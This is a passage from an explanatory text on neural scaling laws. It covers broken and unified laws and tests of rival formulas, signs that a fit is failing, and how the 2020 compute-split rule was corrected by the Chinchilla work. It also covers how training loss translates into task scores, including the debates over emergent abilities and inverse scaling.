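
A formula with a floor can describe a curve that flattens, but not one that suddenly steepens, or one that rises for a while before falling again. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. A "break" is the transition from one to the next. With a single break, the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

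Here y is the quantity to predict, such as loss or error rate, and x is the quantity being scaled. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and d is the value of x at the break. When x is well below d, the last bracket is close to 1, and y − a follows a power law with exponent c₀. When x is well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how gradual the break is, and small values make it sharp. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

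Caballero's team compared the broken law with four older formulas: a power law, a power law with a floor, and two versions that allow for a slow start. On a public collection of scaling data, the broken law gave the best extrapolation for 69% of 72 image-classification curves and 75% of 20 language curves, compared with 14% and 10% for the next-best formula. In another test, the broken law extrapolated accurately to more than 100,000 times the largest scale used to fit it.

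In most of these tests, though, the fitted data already included points near a break. The results show that the formula can continue a curve once a break starts to appear in the data, which is easier than predicting a break from data that end well before it.

Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the size at the break. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, the fit still needed points up to the break at about 415 examples.

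The formula shows why. Suppose c₁ = 1 and the largest fitted run is at a tenth of the break's scale. If f = 1, the loss above the limit a is 9% below the old power law, which a careful experimenter could notice. If f = 0.1, the gap is one part in 100 billion, which no feasible experiment could detect. A break at ten times the scale of the largest run would then fit the data as well as a break at a thousand times that scale, or no break at all.

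### Several variables and the sparse parity experiment

The location of a break in one variable can depend on another. A large model may need fewer training steps than a small one before its loss starts to fall. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken law to several variables at once. For model size N and training data D, the central part of the formula is

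b × N^(−p) × D^(−q) × (1 + (N^r × D^s/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

The exponents p, q, r and s are fitted constants. The break now lies wherever N^r × D^s equals d, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If r and s are equal, the break comes at a fixed value of N × D, and so at a fixed amount of training compute. The complete formula also has terms for bottlenecks in a single variable, for the worst possible performance, and for the harm from overfitting or from a badly chosen setting such as the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training).

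This unified law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the original Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 0.4%, against 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula. On the 2023 repeated-data runs, it was 0.8%, against 6.2% for the formula Muennighoff and colleagues had designed for those runs. The comparison also included three simplified versions of the unified law. With enough breaks, these can approximate the same curves as the full version, but each was best on far fewer tasks. Since all four are equally flexible, the full version's advantage must come from its built-in structure.

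The sparse parity experiment tests how far that structure helps with an unseen break. Each input is a string of 40 bits, and the correct answer depends on whether the number of 1s among four particular bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which of the 91,390 possible sets of four is the right one. Knowing three of the bits is no better than knowing none, because the fourth can always reverse the answer. The network shows no progress for the first few hundred training steps, and then its error drops.

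Caballero and colleagues varied the network's width and the number of training steps, averaged more than 100 runs at each point, and extrapolated the resulting surface accurately. They then repeated the fit on a noise-free simulation to find out which points it needed. Their main finding is that a fit can extrapolate past a break only if the region enclosed by the fitted points comes close enough to it. How close depends on how sharp the break is, so no single distance is safe for every curve.

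More data from the same region is a poor substitute for runs closer to the target. When the team varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900, a small number was enough for accurate extrapolation. A forecaster worried about a break should therefore use spare compute for one or two of these closer runs, even if that means fewer small ones.

A flexible formula can describe a break only once the data show it. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a broken law with enough segments can fit any smooth curve. It chooses the number of breaks by holding out the largest of the fitted points and checking which number predicts them best. This works for breaks inside the observed range, but it gives no reason to add or rule out a break beyond that range.

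### Rival formulas in independent tests

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, compared the broken law with the same four older formulas on a wider set of curves. The broken law's extra constants helped on 16 curves with double descent, where the error falls, rises and falls again. It was the best of the five there, with a typical error of about 5%, compared with 9% for the next best. On 192 curves from large language models, which have simpler shapes, the extra constants did harm, and the broken law was the worst, with an error of about 10%, compared with 4% for the best.

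The broken law also fails on double descent when the data end while the error is rising, because it predicts that the error will rise forever. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial curves in which such rises always end, and the network beat all five formulas on both sets of curves. But they deliberately didn't train it to predict breaks from a curve that was still falling smoothly, because they judged that almost anything could happen next and that allowing for all of it would make the ordinary predictions worse.

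Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested both of Caballero's formulas on a different kind of model, one that predicts how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions. They fitted each formula to the best results at each compute budget from models of 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the results for models of 4 billion and 8 billion. Their own candidate was a "second-order" power law,

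L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

in which the exponent changes steadily with compute. The average held-out errors, for losses of roughly 0.2, were:

| Formula | Real robot | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken law, one break | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law, one break | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The second-order law predicted the held-out models best on both the simulation and the real-robot data, and the unified law did worse in simulation than the simple power law. But compute was the only variable, so the test didn't use the unified law's main feature. Zholus and colleagues also chose the second-order law because it did best on these held-out models, so they would need a still larger model to confirm it. The law also can't hold at every scale. With the constants fitted to the real-robot data, it implies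 that loss rises with compute below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, though their smallest run used 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The second-order and broken laws gave nearly the same irreducible error, about 0.2 on the real robot and 0.17 in simulation. The team concluded that its models were close to saturation under the current training and data. But the fitted irreducible error fell when the team changed the final phase of training, using sharper images and making the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two, so the value both laws had given was specific to the earlier training recipe.

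Simple formulas also predict scores on particular tasks well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared a simple power law with the broken law on models using up to 6.7 times the fitted compute. Both predicted accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average, and the power law was slightly closer. To guard against a lucky split, the paper repeated the test with different cutoffs between fitted and held-out runs. The power law was generally more reliable, although the broken law sometimes did better.

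A change of model family was a harder test than a change of scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) fitted the broken law and a simpler S-shaped curve to one family's scores on 66 tasks. Both formulas had about four times as much error on families with different training data, sizes and architectures as on new runs from the original family, even when given the new models' true losses.

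### Warning signs and false alarms

Four statistical signs can indicate that a fitted law is failing or about to fail. A sharp break can occur without any of them appearing first, and each can also appear when the law still holds.

#### Curved residuals

Residuals that form a curve or a saddle suggest that the formula has the wrong shape or lacks a variable, but poor tuning of the small runs can cause the same pattern. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying how many settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters they tried at each model size. With 4 settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

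Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 8% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. If a developer tunes every size with equal effort, the small models will probably end up further above their best loss than the large ones. The fitted curve will then be too steep, and larger runs will have a higher loss than it predicts even if the underlying law hasn't changed.

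The large run can also be badly tuned, because developers often extrapolate its settings from smaller runs. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that the usual straight-line rule for the best learning rate holds only locally, and that errors in extrapolating it lead to extra compute. Before concluding that a loss curve has bent, a developer should try a few learning rates above and below the one chosen.

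#### Drifting exponents

An exponent that changes from window to window rules out a pure power law, but it doesn't show that a regime boundary is near. In the worked example, the exponent fell by a third even though the process didn't change.

The forecaster can subtract the floor before calculating the exponents, but an error in the floor creates a new drift. In the example, subtracting 1.6 instead of the true 1.7 makes the exponent appear to fall from 0.28 to 0.26. Subtracting 1.8 makes it appear to rise from 0.32 to 0.35. A forecaster could read the first as progress slowing and the second as it speeding up, though the true exponent is 0.3 throughout. A drift is worth taking seriously if it persists for every floor that fits the data reasonably well.

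#### Growing spread between seeds

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed may reach a break at slightly different scales. Near a sharp break, some will have improved while others haven't, so their results spread out and the average is typical of neither group. Plotting the runs individually shows this split.

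The spread on a logarithmic axis can also grow because the score has become small. On a test of 1,000 questions, an error rate of 20% typically varies by chance by about 1.3 points, or 6% of its value. An error rate of 1% varies by only 0.3 points, but that is about 30% of its value. The spread also depends on which variable is scaled. In their 2022 paper, Caballero and colleagues found more variation between seeds when they scaled model size than when they scaled the amount of data. Many of their task curves would have needed many more than seven model sizes to extrapolate accurately.

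#### Disagreement between equally good formulas

If two formulas fit the data equally well but give different predictions for the target, the data can't show which prediction is right. With the constants from *RoboJEPA*, the ordinary and second-order power laws both give a loss of about 0.23 on the real-robot data at 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the largest run, they give 0.208 and 0.219. This 5% gap is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, since both formulas could be wrong. Two laws fitted in the same paper can also contradict each other, as the 2020 laws for compute and data did.

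Comparing fitted constants instead of predictions causes the false alarm here. Lourie's team fitted the same formula to independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly. This variation barely affects a forecast one step beyond the data, but it becomes a serious problem at scales where the irreducible loss makes up most of the total loss.

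Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two transformer designs that place the normalization layers (the steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range) in different positions. The fitted curves predicted that the design that was worse at every tested size would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. Both fits predicted the held-out models about equally well. The team preferred the design that was better near the tested sizes and easier to tune over the one that won only in a distant extrapolation.

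## A worked case: how the 2020 rule for splitting compute failed

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this choice in 2020, and it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers were building models far too large for their data. Other researchers have since reproduced the faulty result and traced most of its causes.

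### The rule and its contradiction

For each compute budget C, Kaplan's team looked for the model size N that gave the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.73. Because C ≈ 6ND, the number of training tokens D grew only as C^0.27. Ten times the compute therefore meant about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. The team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

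The models in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), and the dataset had about 22 billion tokens. In most runs, the learning rate rose over the first 3,000 steps, a phase called warmup, and then fell slowly until step 250,000. The team estimated the loss of a shorter run by reading the loss partway through a long one.

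Extending the rule to larger budgets led to the contradiction described in the background. The compute law and the data law cross near 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, so at least one of them must fail by that point. The team also found a conflict over how fast data should grow. Keeping overfitting under control required data to grow as N^0.74, which under their rule means C^0.54, twice the exponent for data in the rule.

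The crossing is too unstable to support the conjecture by Kaplan and colleagues that the loss there, about 1.7, is a rough estimate of the entropy of text. Recalculating the crossing from the rounded constants in their paper moves it from about 10²⁴ to about 10²⁵ FLOP and lowers the loss there to about 1.5.

The crossing came mostly from how little data the rule allowed. Loss fell with data as D^−0.095, so if tokens had grown as C^0.5, the data law would have let loss fall as C^−0.048, almost exactly matching the compute law's C^−0.050. The paper's own overfitting condition also implied that data should grow faster than the rule allowed. Combining D ∝ N^0.74 with C ≈ 6ND gives a model size that grows as C^0.57, not C^0.73. This was a reason to check the 0.73 exponent but not proof that it was wrong, because the condition concerns overfitting rather than the best use of compute.

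### The Chinchilla experiments

Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes with four different run lengths each, and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Loss plotted against size formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. The exponent was 0.49.
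- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses and calculated the best split from the constants. The exponent was 0.46.

In the third method, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens at the best split does not change the loss, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Together with C ≈ 6ND, this gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

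The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 grows quickly with compute:

| Increase in compute | 2020 rule: parameters | 2020 rule: tokens | Equal growth: parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |
| 1,000,000 times | 24,000 times | 42 times | 1,000 times each |

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP. The 2020 rule put the best model size at 4.68 billion parameters, and their first method put it at 2.86 billion. They trained models with 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters and the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with lower loss.

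Their larger test used the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that budget. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat Gopher on nearly every task. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four.

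Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so the split doesn't necessarily account for the whole improvement. Gopher also didn't follow the 2020 rule exactly. Applying the rule as Hoffmann and colleagues did at 10²¹ FLOP gives about 480 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens for Gopher's budget. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOP is therefore the cleaner test of the rule, and the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher shows that the new split worked at nearly 600 times the compute.

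### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. A model does best if its learning rate has fallen to a low value by the end of training. In the 2020 experiments the rate was still high partway through a run, so the losses measured at that point were worse than a short run with a matching schedule would have achieved. That made training on less data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed experimentally that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they didn't test whether it changes the best split.

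Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, which is that Kaplan's team left embedding parameters out of its count. Using the model shapes from the Chinchilla experiments, they estimated that a model with N non-embedding parameters has about 47,500 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. Embeddings therefore add nearly 5 million parameters to a model counted as having 1 million, but only about 5% to a model counted as having 1 billion. Between those two models, the counted size grows 1,000-fold, but the total size grows only about 180-fold.

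Pearce and Song then took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embeddings from its counts of parameters and compute, and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. The best model size no longer followed an exact power law, but a power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants they used. They also trained five models, each with fewer than 5 million parameters including embeddings. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

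Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 procedure and corrected it step by step. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two datasets. These are the results on one of them, a collection of web text called RefinedWeb:

| Procedure | Exponent for model size | Range of best tokens per parameter | Variation explained by the power law |
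|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 procedure | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 | 99.9% |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 | 99.8% |
| Also shorten warmup for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 | 99.3% |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 | 99.8% |
| Drop the decay, but tune the optimizer for each size | 0.50 | 14 to 16 | 99.7% |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues didn't count this layer's compute, perhaps because their models used the same table for this layer and for the embeddings. The omission excluded about 90% of the compute in Porian's smallest models but only about 10% in the largest.

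The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model should finish training after about 100 million tokens, long before the warmup ends. Small models had to train for too long just to get past the warmup. This inflated the apparent best number of tokens at small compute budgets, so that number seemed to grow slowly as compute increased.

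The batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment, was also fixed. At about half a million tokens per batch, the best small models were adjusted only a few hundred times. Porian and colleagues used small models to fit rules for the best batch size and learning rate, then applied those rules across the range. For small batches, they also had to change the setting that controls how much the optimizer averages over past steps.

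Both papers contradict Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. In Porian's experiments, matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final procedure reached 0.50 with no decay. Pearce and Song found that replacing Kaplan's schedule with Hoffmann's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49. Decay lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets, but it has little effect on the best split. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, still attributes the 2020 result to the use of early, unconverged stages of training.

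Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to counting, while Porian and colleagues find three substantial causes. They differ partly because they set out to explain different results. Porian's team started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, and Pearce and Song from the published 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimizer but restored the counting and warmup errors, they got 0.72. Pearce and Song didn't identify the warmup problem, and their experiments used about a thousandth of the compute. Bryant and Liu note that Kaplan's raw data aren't public, so both explanations rest on reconstructions.

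### Errors in Chinchilla's third fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' first two methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but their fitted formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated by recovering the data from a published chart, where the position and colour of each point gave a run's size, compute and loss. They then refitted the formula to 240 of the runs:

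| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |

The new constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods.

Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made the value so small that the search for the constants stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake explains why the reported 80% confidence interval for the exponent was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu's team calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500.

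Rounding introduced further error. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, because even a small change in the exponent matters when the base is so large.

The corrected constants change the predicted loss as well as the best split. The floor is now 1.82, higher than the 1.81 that the original constants predict for a 700-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens. For the planned model in the worked record, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the predicted loss rises from 1.95 to 2.02. This 4% increase comes only from refitting and is larger than the changes from varying the data exponent beyond the fitted range.

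The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference is only 0.03, but by this estimate a model with the best split could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

The replication has its own weaknesses. Losses read from the chart's colours are accurate only to within about 0.01, and the new estimate of B has a standard error of nearly 1,300. Besiroglu and colleagues also left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were far higher than the formula predicted. Including them raises β to 0.45 and the best ratio to about 26.

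### The best ratio today

The advice to grow parameters and tokens in equal proportion has held up better than any exact ratio of tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the exponents and the ratio change little despite sizeable errors in the original parameter counts. But at budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu's fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

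The second method may need correcting too. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the method's parabola fits. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, finds that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting procedure can significantly change a study's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate them.

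The best split may also depend on the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code. DeepSeek reported 0.578 on the OpenWebText2 dataset and attributed the higher value to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data.

The figure of 20 is also limited because it minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget, ignoring the running costs that lead developers to over-train. Bryant and Liu include the price of data in their version of the calculation. As data become more expensive, the best plan uses fewer unique tokens and more passes over them.

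### Signs visible in 2020

The crossing was the clearest warning, and Kaplan and colleagues reported it themselves. But the rule was already wrong at 10²¹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute at the crossing.

The 2020 paper contained other warnings. Correcting for batch size had moved the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, so the result was sensitive to the training procedure. Porian and colleagues point out that in one of the paper's charts, the best number of training steps at many compute budgets is close to or below the 3,000 steps used for warmup. Kaplan and colleagues also included the caveat that they hadn't tried higher learning rates for short runs, although the rule depended on how well short runs could do.

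Checking how well the power law fit the data would not have revealed the error. In Porian's experiments, the power law with the wrong exponent, 0.84, explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than the one with the right exponent. The curve of loss against compute also looked normal, because two errors in the old procedure nearly cancelled. The procedure made small models perform worse than they should have, but it also undercounted their compute.

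They didn't cancel for the best model size, which is hard to locate because loss changes little around it. Kaplan estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A small bias that depends on model size can therefore shift the apparent best size a long way.

The form of the 2020 loss laws also contributed to the failure, because it put no floor on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Kaplan's formula for size and data to runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then tested it at other ratios. Kaplan's formula explained 50% of the variation on average, compared with 78% for the Chinchilla formula. Part of the older form has still proved useful, as the modified formula of Videau and colleagues takes its interaction between size and data from Kaplan's.

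The rule for splitting compute failed mainly because of the experimental procedure. Porian and colleagues kept the power-law form and roughly the same range of model sizes, and correcting the procedure alone brought the exponent down to 0.50. They fit the corrected law using budgets of at most 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, yet it predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget, which is 23,000 times larger, to within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

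The range of model sizes in the 2020 experiments made the errors in the protocol worse, because the neglected variables had their largest effects on the smallest models. These effects shrank as the models grew, whereas the effect of the W boson, which Fermi's theory leaves out, grows with energy. The neglected variables changed the slope of the line within the fitted range, so a bend at the upper end of that range could not have revealed them.

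A direct comparison could have shown that the 2020 rule was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two runs at 10²¹ FLOP, each using about 1/600 of Gopher's compute. A full-length run of Kaplan's largest model would have used slightly more than either.

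## Predicting task scores from training loss

Scaling laws such as Chinchilla's predict training loss, but most readers of a forecast want to know what the model will be able to do. Predicting that requires a second relationship, from loss to task score. This relationship holds only within its own range, and it can break down while loss is still falling exactly as predicted.

### How a smooth loss can produce a jump in score

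Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer earns credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Its success rate is 11% when p is 80%, 35% when p is 90%, and 60% when p is 95%.

If each step is a single token, its loss is −ln p. A task with k steps then has a score of e^(−kL), where L is the average loss per step:

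| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Score on a 10-step task | Score on a 30-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 74% |

A forecaster who had tested only models with up to 50% accuracy per step would have seen scores of about zero on both tasks and had no trend to extrapolate. The formula also implies that if the true loss per step is 0.02 higher than predicted, the score on the ten-step task will be 29% instead of the predicted 35%, and the score on the 30-step task will be 2.3% instead of 4.2%.

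Real errors aren't independent. If some problems are easier for a model than others at every step, its average score will be higher than p¹⁰.

Training loss also averages over all kinds of text, which can hide a large change on one task. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000, and a model's probability of giving the right digit rises from 50% to 95%. The loss on those tokens falls by 0.64 nats, which lowers the overall loss by only 0.00006 nats.

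Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% and one wrong answer 35%, it gets the question wrong. A better model might give them 40% and 45%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it still gets the question wrong.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

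A larger model passed a predicted ceiling on the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both performed at chance, and GPT-3's developers had suspected that the model's design was the cause, because it reads text in one direction only. PaLM, a Google model that also reads in one direction, beat chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters and trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

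Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that most of the jumps come from the metric, by the same arithmetic as in the ten-step example, and tested the argument in several ways:

- They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of each answer were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right. The jump turned into a smooth improvement.
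- They made the test sets larger, and found that small models with apparent scores of zero were in fact slightly better than chance.
- They surveyed the BIG-bench collection and found that more than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability.
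- They produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitably harsh metric.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but thought this explanation was incomplete because they also saw jumps in performance on classification tasks, which require only one step to answer.

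Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, according to its 2023 technical report. It did this by extrapolating a smoother metric, the average logarithm of the success rate, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction excluded the 15 hardest problems. The method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, so it could not have predicted an ability that those models lacked altogether.

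Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and plotted their scores against loss instead of size. On MMLU and several other tests, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The same threshold appeared when they scored the models by the probability given to the right answer and by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, even though both measures change gradually as a model becomes more confident.

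The loss threshold of 2.2 applies to one corpus and one tokenizer, and the team could find it only because some of its models had passed it.

The metric explanation is convincing for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, which account for many of the best-known jumps. But a forecaster can use it only if someone has found the smooth metric in advance and knows how to convert it into the score that matters to users, such as whether a program runs rather than whether it is nearly right.

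### Inverse scaling that reversed

Some scores get worse as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, was a public contest to find tasks with this pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries.

In one winner, Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. The prompt begins with solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The final question breaks the pattern, for example with a bad bet that won. A model can match the examples by judging from either the odds or the result, but only the odds give the right answer to the final question. Small models guessed, while larger ones were better at picking up the pattern but used the easier method of looking at the result, so their scores fell below chance.

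In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues evaluated PaLM models trained with up to five times the compute of any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six had become U-shaped, with scores that fell and then rose again, and one improved throughout. A forecaster who had extrapolated the contest's falling scores to these larger models would have been wrong about those seven tasks. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4 gives its score on Hindsight Neglect as 100%.

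Their explanation is that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Medium-sized models can do the distractor but not the real task, while large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. The neglected variable is the ability to do the real task, which did not affect any model's score in the original range.

This explanation doesn't predict the model size at which scores on a given task will start to rise, and on four of the tasks they were still not rising at PaLM's scale. McKenzie and colleagues also describe the opposite pattern, an inverted U, in which scores improve and then fall. They concluded that scaling trends are a less reliable guide to larger models than researchers had thought. A score that has risen steadily may therefore also fall later, particularly if the test allows a shortcut that gives the right answer only for some questions.

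### How often task scores follow a simple law

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho measured how common these irregularities are. ("Downstream" tasks are the ones people use a model for after training.) They reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and looked for a straight-line relationship between loss and a simple transformation of the score. They found a good fit for 39% of the tasks. The others showed inverse scaling, sudden jumps, curves that changed direction, heavy noise or no trend at all.

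Small differences in the setup could also alter the pattern. For instance, measuring the loss on different text could change which of two training datasets looked better for a task.

The 39% doesn't estimate how often forecasts for leading models will succeed. The models in those results had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the tasks were probably too hard for them, so some of the curves with no trend may only show models guessing. On the other hand, fitting a curve well is easier than accurately predicting the result of a larger held-out run.

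Late in 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reported better results with a power law that predicted held-out accuracy to within 3 percentage points. The law applies to the negative logarithm of accuracy, the quantity that also stays proportional to loss in the ten-step example. The paper predicts this quantity directly from compute. It found that predicting the loss first and then the score gave less accurate extrapolations because the errors of the two stages combine.

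The two papers can both be right, because the 2025 power law covers a narrower set of conditions: a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, one training recipe, and popular benchmarks on which its models had already begun to improve. A developer planning the next model in a family often works under similar conditions, but someone predicting another company's model doesn't. Hu and colleagues' fourfold increase in error on new model families gives some idea of how much less accurate predictions can be outside those conditions.

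### Attainable scores at a given training compute

A forecaster without access to a developer's training runs may be able to predict the best score that anyone will reach with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from thousands of models whose parameters are public. It compares each model's score with the compute used for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The scores come from models that had also been through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

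For each of six benchmarks, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, so about 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below the curve. They then grouped the models into four successive periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next.

| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Curve over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some early drift |
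| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
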